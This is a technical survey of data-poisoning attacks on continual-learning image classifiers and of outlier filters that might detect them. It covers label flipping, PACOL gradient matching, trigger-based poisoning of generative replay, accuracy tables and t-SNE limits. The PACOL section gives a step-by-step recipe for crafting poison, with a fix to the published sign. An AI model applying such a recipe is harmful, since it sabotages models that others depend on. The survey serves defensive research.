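# Detecting poisoned training samples in continual learning

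## Continual learning and poisoned training data

Continual learning means training one machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. The usual alternative is to retrain the model from scratch on old and new data together. Practitioners in industry tend to do this even though it takes a lot of computation, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Continual learning avoids most of that computation, and it remains possible when privacy rules or a lack of storage prevent anyone from keeping the old data. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a cancer-detection system that has to learn new types of cancer as researchers discover them.

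In continual learning, an attacker who can add a few samples to a later task's training data can make the model forget an earlier task without touching the earlier task's data. The earlier task is called the target task, and any task whose training data contain the attacker's samples is called a poisoned task. The obvious defence is to screen incoming data. How well screening can work depends a good deal on how the learner retains old knowledge and on what the defender still has access to.

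### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. When data from a second task replace data from the first, each adjustment lowers the loss on the second task, and nothing keeps the parameters near the values that suited the first. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and found that even a little training on the second set caused drastic forgetting of the first. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting catastrophic because they thought it was so much worse than human forgetting. These results contradicted a 1986 supposition by Hinton and colleagues that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. The same network learns both tasks if their samples are mixed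 together during training, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

Freezing the parameters would prevent forgetting, but the network would learn nothing new. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge stability and the ability to acquire new knowledge plasticity, and most improvements in one reduce the other somewhat. An average over tasks can hide which of the two has failed. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a model with 0% accuracy on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as a model with 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Averaging also helps an attacker, because a loss of 50 percentage points on one task out of five lowers the average by only 10 points.

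### Three settings and their benchmarks

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, sort continual-learning problems by what the model has to work out at test time.

In task-incremental learning, the model receives the identity of the task along with each test sample. A common example is Split MNIST, which divides the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits (60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels) into five tasks of two digits each. For an image from the first task, the model only has to distinguish between 0 and 1.

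In domain-incremental learning, every task has the same classes but different inputs, and the model is not given the task identity of test samples. In Rotation MNIST, for example, each of five tasks contains all ten digits, rotated by an angle that differs between tasks. The model has to classify the digit without being given the angle.

Class-incremental learning is harder because each task adds new classes, and the model must choose among all the classes seen in training so far. Split CIFAR-100 divides a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes into tasks. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) puts 50 classes in the first task and ten in each of five later tasks, so the final model must choose among 100.

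The setting depends on the test conditions, so the same sequence of tasks can be used in all three settings. Authors also use the settings' names differently. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) use "task-incremental" for experiments on Split MNIST, Split SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Split CIFAR-10 in which the model predicts without task identities. Those experiments are class-incremental under the definitions of van de Ven and Tolias, so accuracies reported under the same name may not be comparable across papers.

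All of these benchmarks have sharp boundaries between tasks. In practice, one kind of data may change gradually into the next, leaving no natural point at which to stop and inspect a whole task. The benchmarks are also small and clean, so 28-pixel digits, for example, are a fairly easy test for a filter.

### Families of learner

Regularisation methods add a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to earlier tasks. Write $\theta_i$ for the $i$-th parameter, $\theta_i^*$ for its value at the end of the previous task and $I_i$ for its estimated importance. The learner then minimises

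$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the network more stable but less plastic. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate $I_i$. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. After each task, it takes the gradient of the log-probability of the network's own prediction for every training sample, squares it and averages over the samples. A parameter therefore gets a high importance if a small change to it would alter the predictions a lot. The original version keeps a separate penalty, with its own reference values, for each past task; online EWC merges the importances into a running sum and keeps only the latest reference values. Synaptic intelligence (SI) calculates importance during training. It measures how much each parameter's movement reduced the loss, and divides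 that by the square of the distance the parameter moved, plus a small constant.

A penalty of this sort keeps the model close to reference values from the last task. If that task was poisoned, those values reflect the poisoning, and the penalty helps preserve its effects during the next task.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no old data but keeps a copy of the model from before the new task. It runs the new task's inputs through the copy and records the probabilities that the copy assigns to the old classes. The model in training learns to reproduce those probabilities along with the new labels, a technique called distillation. For example, a model that has learned the digits 0 and 1 in effect rehearses them on pictures of 2 and 3. This helps to some degree when the inputs of different tasks resemble each other. It failed when van de Ven and Tolias scrambled the pixels differently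 for each task.

Stored replay is a more direct approach, in which the learner keeps some samples of earlier tasks in a replay memory and mixes them into later training. The well-known method iCaRL divides a fixed number of places in the memory equally among the classes. For each class, it picks samples whose average in the network's internal representation is close to the average of the whole class. It later assigns a test image to the class with the nearest average. Experiments in *SuRe* (2025) suggest that replay is also a highly effective and reliable baseline for continual learning in large language models. Replay creates a security risk because a poisoned sample that enters the memory can be replayed in every later task.

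Generative replay replaces the stored samples with artificial ones. A second network learns to produce inputs like those of past tasks, and the main model trains on a mixture of current data $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ and generated data $\mathcal{D}_g$:

$$r\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_\tau) + (1-r)\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_g), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of the current task. At the fifth task the current data carry a fifth of the weight. Deep generative replay (DGR) is the version that Liu and Ditzler attack.

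The families differ sharply in how much they retain. van de Ven and Tolias trained the same small network with each method on Split MNIST, 20 times over, and measured the average accuracy across all five tasks:

| Learner | Task-incremental (%) | Domain-incremental (%) | Class-incremental (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
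| LwF | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| DGR | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| iCaRL, up to 2,000 stored images | – | – | 94.6 |
| Training on all data so far | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

A network that knows only the two digits of the final task scores 20% in the last column. In the class-incremental setting, storing even one image per class beat every regularisation method. In this setting, EWC and SI retain hardly any old knowledge for an attack to destroy, so attacking them is informative only in the easier settings.

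### Poisoning, and what the attacker knows

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks on training from attacks on a finished model. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, which corrupts the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a test input so that a model already in service gets it wrong. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a hidden pattern in the training data and must later add the same pattern to test inputs. An attacker who wants the model to forget a task doesn't need to alter test inputs, because the poisoned model will make errors on ordinary images of that task.

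In a label-flipping attack, the poison consists of samples with wrong class labels, often taken from the target task. Other attacks keep the original labels and make a small, optimised change to the input. A small amount of poison can do great harm. Liu and Ditzler made mislabelled digits 1% of the training data in the fourth and fifth tasks of Split MNIST, and a DGR learner's accuracy on the first task fell from 87% to 23%, while its accuracy on the fifth stayed at 98%. Replaying samples of the first task was not enough to counteract the poison.

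Papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-, grey- or black-box. In Liu and Ditzler's definitions for continual learners, a white-box attacker has the model's current parameters and the data of both the incoming task and the target task, but not the importance values of a regularisation method or the generator of a replay method. A grey-box attacker knows the network's architecture but not its parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Grey- and black-box attackers also lack the exact training data of the target task, so they train a substitute model on a separate sample of similar data and use that model to prepare the poison.

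Keeping the model secret offered little protection. With 1% crafted samples on Split MNIST, accuracy on the target task fell from 87% to about 72% at all three levels of attacker knowledge. Secrecy helped somewhat on Rotation MNIST with 5% crafted samples, where accuracy fell from 93% to 83% under the white-box attack and to 87% under the black-box attack. These results come from small networks trained on digit images, and a substitute model may imitate a large model less well.

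Some attackers know even less. Pawlak and colleagues compared six earlier attacks on continual learners and found that four required access to the data of several tasks and four required access to the model. They consider both requirements unrealistic, and instead study a supplier who holds the data of one task, has never seen the model and does not know when the data will be used for training. At the other extreme, Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume an adversary who knows the model's current state and the current dataset. Defenders would be wise to plan for more than the weakest attacker, since Kluss and Bunzel list a malicious employee, a breached database server and an outsourced training contract among the ways an attacker could gain access.

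### What the defender has

When a new task arrives, the defender has the task's data and the current model, and can save a copy of the model before training. The defender may also have a small replay memory, but usually lacks a trusted validation set, meaning clean samples from every earlier task on which to check the model after each update.

This lack is partly a convention of the research field. Many studies tune their methods on held-out data from all tasks. Van de Ven and Tolias object that this breaks the rule that a learner may visit each task only once and in order, though they ran such a search themselves to give the competing methods the best possible chance. The simplest way to notice that a model has forgotten its first task is to test it on that task. Without clean samples of it, a defender sees only the accuracy on current data, which barely moved in the Split MNIST attack above.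 A validation set taken from the incoming data helps little, because it comes from the same source as the suspected poison. Where privacy and storage permit, keeping a few verified samples of each task seems well worth breaking the convention.

Testing may also come too early to reveal the poisoning. Kluss and Bunzel describe an attack on plasticity, in which the attacker alters the data of one task so that the model cannot properly learn the next. An evaluation at the end of the poisoned task cannot detect this failure because it occurs only during the next task, whose own data are clean.

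### Why a stream is harder to screen than a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, a defender can compare each sample with all the others and use the majority to define what is normal. In continual learning, data arrives as a stream, and new tasks are expected to differ from earlier ones. A filter that rejects samples unlike past data would therefore reject the new task, and a filter loose enough to accept the new task can also let poisoned samples through.

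Hu and Duan formalise this difficulty for regularisation-based learners. They prove that if an attacker poisons a constant share of all tasks and can shift the pattern of their data, there are cases in which no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model's excess error shrinks to zero, because the malicious shifts are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. This does not mean that every filter will fail in practice. They also prove that a detection-based defence can succeed if the attacker reaches only a fixed number of tasks, however long the stream.

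Detection is also harder because the old data is no longer available. A defender who suspects that a batch of images belongs to an earlier class can check it only against the replay memory or the model's own predictions, and earlier poison may have corrupted both. Parameter changes are also unreliable evidence. Hu and Duan note that a large change after a new task may mean that the task is malicious, or that a harmless task is correcting a model distorted by earlier attacks.

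Most standard methods for cleaning a training set assume that only a small fraction of it is poisoned, and Pawlak and colleagues argue that this assumption may not hold for a data stream. In Split CIFAR-100, a supplier of ten classes provides a tenth of the dataset. A model trained on the whole dataset at once would get the other nine tenths from other suppliers. In continual learning, those ten classes may be an entire task, which would leave a filter that looks for a few odd samples among many normal ones with no normal samples for comparison.

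## How label-flipped and crafted poisons are made, and the traces they leave

A filter can detect only the traces an attack leaves in the data. Label flipping leaves plenty of evidence because the attacker adds images from another task and gives them wrong labels. Crafted samples show neither sign but usually do less harm. Liu and Ditzler tested both kinds of poison on the same learners and benchmarks, so we can compare the harm each kind does with the traces it leaves.

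### Label flipping

Liu and Ditzler insert images of the target task into a later task and give them random wrong labels, which requires no access to the model. They add a random number to the true class number and wrap around at the end of the list, so with ten digits, an 8 shifted by 5 becomes a 3. Earlier work on fixed datasets also searched for the most damaging labels to flip, but random flips proved harmful enough in this attack.

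The benchmark somewhat limits which labels an attacker can use. In Rotation MNIST, any wrong digit is a plausible label. The fifth task of Split MNIST has only the classes 8 and 9, so an attacker who inserts a 0 would have to label it as one of those to pass a simple check of permitted labels.

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the usual cross-entropy loss of a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its label. Let $x$ be an image of the target task, $y$ its true label and $\tilde y$ the false one. Training on the flipped sample raises $p(\tilde y \mid x)$. Since the probabilities add up to one, the loss for the true label obeys

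$$-\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; -\log\bigl(1 - p(\tilde y \mid x)\bigr).$$

Once the false label has a probability of 0.9, the true label can have at most 0.1, so the loss on the true label is at least 2.3. The network also gets worse on other images of the target task, because it processes similar images with the same parameters.

The same effect appears in the gradients. Write $g_{\text{target}}$ for the gradient of the loss on correctly labelled target-task data, and $g$ for the gradient of the added samples. A small training step against $g$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the target task's loss by about

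$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{target}} \cdot g .$$

The loss therefore rises whenever the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. With only two classes, swapping an image's label exactly reverses its gradient's direction, so every step that fits the false label moves the model away from the true one.

In a fixed dataset, many correctly labelled images of the same class would counteract the flipped ones. A regularisation method trains on none of those correct images during the later task, so only its penalty resists the change the flipped labels cause. Liu and Ditzler state that flipping is much more damaging to continual learners than to models trained on a fixed dataset. The argument is plausible, but they ran no comparison experiment on a fixed dataset.

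### Crafted samples and gradient matching

Liu and Ditzler named their second attack PACOL, for "poisoning attacks against continual learners". The attacker may only slightly alter some images of the poisoned task, without changing any labels or inserting images from the target task. The attacker looks for alterations that move the model's parameters in the same way as label-flipped samples would.

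The derivation starts from a single step of gradient descent, without any regularisation penalty or replayed data. Let $\theta$ be the parameters before the step, $f$ the network, $(X_{\text{new}}, Y_{\text{new}})$ the data of the poisoned task and $(X_{\text{old}}, \tilde Y_{\text{old}})$ some images of the target task with flipped labels. If the attacker adds the flipped samples, the step leads to

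$$\theta_{\text{flip}} = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X_{\text{new}};\theta), Y_{\text{new}}\bigr) - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X_{\text{old}};\theta), \tilde Y_{\text{old}}\bigr).$$

Suppose that the attacker instead adds images of the new task with a small change $\delta$ and their correct labels. The step then leads to

$$\theta_{\text{craft}} = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X_{\text{new}};\theta), Y_{\text{new}}\bigr) - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X_{\text{new}}+\delta;\theta), Y_{\text{new}}\bigr).$$

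Only the last terms differ. If the attacker could make them equal, the two steps would end at the same parameters, and the crafted samples would damage the target task exactly as much as the flipped ones. PACOL therefore looks for the change that brings the two gradients as close together as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \operatorname{dist}\Bigl(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X_{\text{new}}+\delta;\theta), Y_{\text{new}}\bigr),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X_{\text{old}};\theta), \tilde Y_{\text{old}}\bigr)\Bigr) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

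This is gradient matching. The attacker needs target-task images to compute the second gradient, but those images never enter the training data.

Liu and Ditzler compare gradients $p$ and $q$ using two distances, the squared $\ell_2$ distance $\|p-q\|_2^2$ and the negative cosine similarity $-\,p\cdot q / (\|p\|\,\|q\|)$. The squared distance depends on both length and direction. The cosine depends only on direction, so a sample can match perfectly by cosine and still move the parameters very little. For example, if the flipped gradient is $(10, 0)$, a crafted gradient of $(1, 0)$ has a negative cosine of $-1$, the best possible value, but a squared distance of 81. A crafted gradient of $(8, 6)$ has a worse negative cosine, $-0.8$, but a smaller squared distance, 40.

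The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The tests on regularisation methods used a limit of 25.5/255, a tenth of the range from black to white, and the tests on generative replay used 16/255, or about 6%.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the flipped samples at the current parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the altered images with their original labels, and measure its distance from the flipped gradient.
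3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that reduces the distance, and cut off any change beyond $\varepsilon$ or outside the valid range of pixel values. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 40 iterations.
4. Update a copy of the model on the altered images, and start again from step 1 with the new parameters.

Liu and Ditzler ran ten such rounds against regularisation methods and fifteen against generative replay. The updates in step 4 matter because the parameters change during real training, and a sample that matches at only one setting of the parameters may soon stop working. Anyone who reproduces the attack should check the sign in step 3, because the published pseudo-code adds the pixel gradient, which is correct for maximising cosine similarity but wrong for minimising a distance.

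The match is never exact, because the pixel limit restricts it and the victim's training differs a good deal from the single step in the derivation. In the tests on regularisation methods, training took 5,000 steps per task and included a penalty that the derivation leaves out. Crafted samples should therefore do less harm than the flipped samples they imitate, and in most of the experiments they did.

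### How much damage each poison does

In all of these experiments, the learner trained on five tasks, of which the first was the target and the last two were poisoned. The regularisation methods used a small fully connected network, and Liu and Ditzler averaged their results over ten runs. DGR, the generative-replay learner, used convolutional networks, and Liu and Ditzler do not report how many runs they did for it. The table gives the final accuracy on the target task in per cent. The crafted samples come from the white-box attack, and the percentages in the headings are shares of the poisoned tasks' training data.

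| Learner and benchmark | Clean | 1% flipped | 3% flipped | 1% crafted | 3% crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGR, Rotation MNIST | 93.3 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| DGR, Split MNIST | 87.1 | 22.9 | 8.9 | 71.9 | 68.0 |
| DGR, Split SVHN | 71.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| DGR, Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 71.9 | 76.9 | 76.3 |
| EWC, Rotation MNIST | 63.2 | 60.8 | 41.1 | 59.7 | 58.2 |
| Online EWC, Rotation MNIST | 64.8 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
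| SI, Rotation MNIST | 54.5 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 52.8 | 49.3 |

Label flipping does far more harm than crafted poisoning in most rows of the table. On Rotation MNIST with DGR, making 1% of the samples label-flipped lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points, while the same share of crafted samples lowered it by six. Raising the crafted share to 5% did not close the gap, as accuracy was still 83.4%. A filter that catches flipped samples but misses crafted ones would therefore still prevent most of the damage measured on these digit benchmarks.

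Some of the smaller differences may be noise. EWC's clean accuracy has a margin of about three points either way, as large as the effect of 1% of either poison. The effect was clear at 5%, where EWC's accuracy on the target task fell to 33.0% with flipped samples and 55.7% with crafted ones.

Split CIFAR-10 is the exception among the replay results. 1% of either poison lowered accuracy by less than two points, and Liu and Ditzler don't explain why. Label flipping worked well on Split SVHN with the same type of network, so colour photographs are not immune in general. The effect of the crafted samples is harder to judge because Liu and Ditzler used the squared distance on the digit sets derived from MNIST and the cosine on both photographic sets. The weaker results on photographs may therefore reflect the choice of distance as well as the data.

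DGR lost more accuracy to 1% of flipped samples on Rotation MNIST than any regularisation method did, although its accuracy without them was also higher. The loss is surprisingly large given how little weight the flipped samples carry. In the fifth task, the current data gets a fifth of the training weight, so the 1% that is flipped carries 0.2% of the total. If the generator reproduces the four earlier tasks equally, correctly labelled images of the target task carry 20%, a hundred times as much. One possible explanation is that the classifier learns to tell real images from generated ones. It could then keep the right labels for generated digits but learn the wrong ones for real digits, which would lower test accuracy because the test images are real. Liu and Ditzler did not test this.

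As on Split MNIST, accuracy on the current task did not reliably reveal poisoning. On Rotation MNIST with DGR, it was 94.5% without poison, 94.7% with 1% flipped samples, and 97.0% with crafted ones. Under EWC, 5% flipped samples lowered it from 65.9% to 60.3%, but a defender would have needed a clean run to notice the drop.

### Related attacks from 2022 to 2026

PACOL grew out of a 2022 attack. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, Li and Ditzler matched gradients by cosine similarity but calculated the flipped gradient only once, at a single set of parameters. They tested the attack on regularisation methods and averaged the results over five runs. One of their benchmarks, MNIST Fellowship, presents handwritten digits, then small pictures of clothing, then Japanese characters. With EWC, accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 56.3% when 10%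 of the later data were crafted samples, and to 4.8% when 10% were flipped samples. On Rotation MNIST, the corresponding figures were 73.2%, 68.1% and 34.0%. Crafting 500 images took about 1.8 seconds on one graphics processor.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, trained a second neural network to produce the noise. The noise is added to the new task's images so that a copy of the victim trained on them does badly on the target task, while an extra loss term keeps the copy's predictions on the other old tasks unchanged. The attacker needs data from every task. On permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels in its own fixed order, the attack cut an EWC learner's accuracy on the first task from 90.3% to 60.1%. Random noise within the same limit, a fifth of the brightness range, lowered it only to 86.6%, so the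 pattern of the noise caused most of the drop. Liu and Ditzler report no such control, so some of the modest losses in the crafted columns could in principle come from noise of any kind.

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for old data. The attacker uses the trained model to reconstruct stand-ins for earlier images, searching for inputs that the model assigns strongly to each old class. The attacker then adds noise to the next task's images so that training on them raises the loss on the stand-ins, which worked about as well as real images. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, an EWC learner trained without the noise forgot an average of 5.2 points, measured as the drop in accuracy on each earlier task since it was learned. Noise limited to a tenth of the pixel range raised forgetting to 12.6 points and lowered accuracy on the new task from 68.3% to 51.0%.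 A version of the attack that tries to protect the new task left accuracy there at 58.8% but caused less forgetting, 9.5 points. These main results come from poisoning every image of the last task, so they don't show what poisoning 1% would do.

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, use triggers to attack a task while the learner is still training on it, so that the learner forgets it later. They give a quarter of the task's images a wrong label and a trigger, a pattern that changes 5% of the pixels and differs from image to image. The classifier learns to connect the wrong labels with the triggers and still does well on ordinary test images. The replay generator cannot reproduce such varied patterns properly, so it tends to produce images with the wrong label but no trigger. On Split MNIST, accuracy on the current task stayed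 near 100%, while accuracy on earlier tasks fell to around 25%. When only 5% of images were poisoned, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70%.

Kang and colleagues reject plain label flipping as too easy to detect. In their comparison, flipping 25% of the labels on the current task's images drops accuracy on that task below 20% from the second task onwards, which is easy to notice. Liu and Ditzler's flipped samples are images from an earlier task. They make up as little as 1% of the data and leave accuracy on the current task almost unchanged, so they may not be as easy to notice.

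In more recent work, Kluss and Bunzel widened the range of targets, testing two label-flipping attacks and four gradient-based ones that aim mainly at the learning of new classes. In one flipping attack, the learner trains on images of 2s that are all labeled 9 before it trains on real 9s. On MNIST, this kind of attack lowered an iCaRL learner's accuracy on the later class by up to 62 points. Both flipping attacks alter a whole task, and Kluss and Bunzel leave altering only a small subset to future work.

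Their gradient-based attacks use the loss towards another task's label rather than matching gradients. They changed fewer than half of the 5,000 images in each CIFAR-10 task. The results were erratic when the poison came one task before the victim task. With iCaRL, for example, accuracy on the victim task improved in five of eight cases. Kluss and Bunzel describe adapting existing detectors to poison aimed at a future task as an open problem. *Amnesia* (2026) presents a stealthy attack on replay. The single-supplier attack of Pawlak and colleagues makes it necessary to test whole tasks.

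### What the pixels show

A label-flipped sample is an unaltered image that looks suspicious only because it appears among another task's images. In Rotation MNIST, it is a digit at the wrong angle. In Split CIFAR-10, when the second task is poisoned, it is an aeroplane or a car among birds and cats. A person looking through the images would probably notice it.

A flipped sample in these experiments is both from outside the current task and wrongly labelled, so a filter that removes it may be detecting only the foreign image. Testing the filter on target-task images with correct labels and on current-task images with wrong labels would separate the two explanations, but Liu and Ditzler used neither control in their filter tests. A filter that detects only foreign images would miss labelling errors within the current task and discard correctly labelled old images that could help the learner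 remember earlier tasks.

An attacker who flips labels to erase a target task cannot easily keep the poisoned samples from looking foreign to the data around them. The samples have to resemble the target task, or the false labels will not carry over to its test images. Their foreign appearance is weaker evidence of poisoning when tasks look alike or change gradually into one another.

A crafted sample belongs to the current task and carries faint noise. Li and Ditzler plotted crafted and clean images using t-SNE, a technique designed to keep similar items close together on a two-dimensional map, and each crafted image lay very near its original. This is weak evidence that crafted samples are hard to detect, because the limit on pixel changes already keeps each image close to its original, and a two-dimensional map discards most of the information that a filter could use.

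Noise may be harder to hide in MNIST digits than in photographs. The background of a digit image is mostly pure black, so even slight grey speckles should stand out, while the texture in photographs conceals them better. If the attacker adds crafted copies and leaves the originals in the dataset, each copy differs from its original by at most $\varepsilon$ at any pixel, and a search for near-duplicates could find the pairs. An attacker can avoid this by replacing the originals.

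### What features, labels and gradients show

Feature space describes an image by the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. In this space, a flipped sample should lie far from other samples with the same label, because the network has learned to represent the target task's classes differently. The distance may not be large if the current task is new to the network, since that task's own images may also be widely scattered.

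Crafted samples could leave a trace in feature space as well, and the gradient of the last layer shows why. Let $W$ be that layer's weights, $\phi(x)$ the features of an image, $p(x)$ the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ a vector with a one at the given label and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \bigl(p(x) - e_y\bigr)\,\phi(x)^{\top}.$$

A single crafted sample can reproduce this gradient for one flipped sample only if its features point in the same direction as those of the target-task image. It also needs the same label as the flipped sample, because only the entry for the given label in $p(x) - e_y$ is negative. Gradient matching therefore gives the attacker a reason to push the features of new images towards those of the old task, but the pixel limit restricts how far they can move. The attacker also matches the combined gradient of a batch, which many different sets of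 samples can produce, so no single image has to resemble an old one closely. This may help explain why one filter caught more than half of the crafted samples in the feature space of Split CIFAR-10, although most filters caught very few.

Label agreement separates the two poisons more clearly, since a person would reject the label of a flipped sample but accept that of a crafted one. The current model can also detect flipped labels, as long as it still classifies the target task accurately. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.95, the false label has at most 0.05, and the sample's loss is at least 3.0. When a task introduces new classes, however, a high loss alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because the model also assigns low probabilities to labels it hasn't learned. A confident prediction of an old class is stronger evidence, though a model can also confidently misclassify an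 unfamiliar image.

The traces of poisoning can also change over time. In Kang and colleagues' attack, a poisoned sample arrives with both a trigger and a wrong label, but after the generator has learned from it, often only the wrong label remains. In one test on Split MNIST, 90% of the generator's training images had triggers, but only about 40% of the images it produced did. Searching for triggers is therefore most useful before training, while checking labels remains useful for replayed data.

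The gradient is the only place where both poisons must leave a trace. By the approximation given earlier, a sample raises the target task's loss only if its gradient opposes $g_{\text{target}}$, and PACOL creates this opposition. Gradients from ordinary samples of a new task can also oppose $g_{\text{target}}$, which is why learners forget even without an attacker. A filter would therefore have to look for opposition that is unusually strong or unusually concentrated on one old task.

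The length of a sample's gradient can also help. A flipped sample tends to have a long gradient when the model confidently predicts a different label. A crafted sample has to imitate that length if it is matched by squared distance, but not if it is matched by cosine. Hu and Duan describe the size of the parameter change after a whole task as ambiguous evidence, and it may be weaker still when the poison is sparse. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, a batch of 128 images contains just over one poisoned sample on average, so the change due to the poison may be hard to tell from the rest.

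To measure $g_{\text{target}}$, the defender needs correctly labelled samples of the target task, for example from a clean replay memory. Abbasi and colleagues showed that an attacker can reconstruct usable substitutes from the model alone. A defender could try the same, but Abbasi and colleagues did not test this.

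## Setting up an outlier filter

An outlier filter removes the most unusual samples from the incoming data before the learner trains on them. Security researchers call this data sanitization. Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, describe it as an extreme version of data cleaning, since an attacker has designed the errors to be hard to find. The defender proceeds as follows:

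1. Choose a representation $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers that describes each sample.
2. Calculate an outlier score for every sample in the incoming task.
3. Remove the samples with the highest scores, up to the removal budget, which is the share of incoming samples that the filter may discard.
4. Train the learner on the rest.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives the reasoning behind such filters. Poison that closely resembles clean data shouldn't change the model much, so an attacker has to use samples that differ from clean data somehow. Crafted samples weaken this reasoning because they do some harm while staying close to clean images. Koh and colleagues also assume that the defender fits the filter to clean and poisoned samples together, so any average calculated in step 2 includes the poison.

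### Choosing a representation

Liu and Ditzler tested their filters on raw pixels, in feature space and on a t-SNE map.

Raw pixels don't come from a trained model, so earlier poison cannot have distorted them. But pixel distance is often a poor measure of how similar the content of two images is. Moving a bird a few pixels to the left can put the picture far from the original, while photographs of two different things against the same blue sky may be close together. This is less of a problem for images of centred digits.

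Crafted noise may also change pixel distances only slightly. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 image changes by a tenth of the brightness range, the image moves by $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. In 784 dimensions, noise that behaves like random noise will be almost at right angles to the line between the image and the centre of its class. By Pythagoras, an image that started 7 units from the centre ends up $\sqrt{7^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 7.5$ units away. Ordinary variation in handwriting could easily hide such a small increase.

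Feature space should give more meaningful distances, because a trained network produces similar activations for images of a class it has learned, even if the pixels differ a lot. The defender needs a network trained before the suspect data arrived, because one trained on the incoming task would already have started to fit the false labels and might place flipped samples among genuine samples of the class they are falsely assigned to. Liu and Ditzler used the model trained on the first task, which they consider practical in continual learning. The defender can save this model when the first task ends, and poison in later tasks cannot affect the saved copy.

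Their tests suited this choice rather well because the first task was also the target task, so the network had learned exactly the classes that the flipped samples came from. A real defender doesn't know which task is the target, and a first-task network may represent images of the third task as poorly as those of the new one. The most recent model has seen more classes, but it may also have been trained on more poisoned samples.

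A first-task network is a poor feature extractor when the new task differs greatly from the first. Training on aeroplanes and cars favours only features that separate those two classes, and these may not capture most of what separates birds from cats. The new classes can then overlap in feature space, with foreign images hidden among them. The features may also not reflect the details that an attacker has altered. One rough check is to assign each incoming sample to the nearest class centroid, the average position of the samples with a given label. If the assignments match the supplied labels little more often than chance, either the features don't separate the new classes or a large share of the labels are wrong.

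Results from fixed datasets can overstate how well filtering in feature space would work on a stream. In one experiment in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained the feature extractor on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, then filtered about 500 more images from the same ten classes. When new classes arrive, a continual learner has to filter them with an extractor that was not trained on them.

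The third representation, t-SNE, is better suited to looking at data than to filtering it. To draw its two-dimensional map, it first gives every pair of samples an affinity:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\|x_j - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\bigr)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\bigl(-\|x_k - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\bigr)} .$$

t-SNE adapts the width $\sigma_i$ to each sample and scales the sample's affinities to all the others so that they add up to one. An isolated sample's affinities therefore have the same total as those of a sample in a dense cluster. t-SNE then averages the two affinities between each pair of samples and fits a map with similar affinities, which pulls the isolated sample towards the others.

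Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that t-SNE limits how far an outlier can appear from the other points, relative to their spread. They divide the gap between one point and the rest by the diameter of the rest. On a finished map of a large dataset, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier was in the original data, and in their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the ordinary ones, while principal component analysis, a simpler linear projection, kept most of them apart. They conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers.

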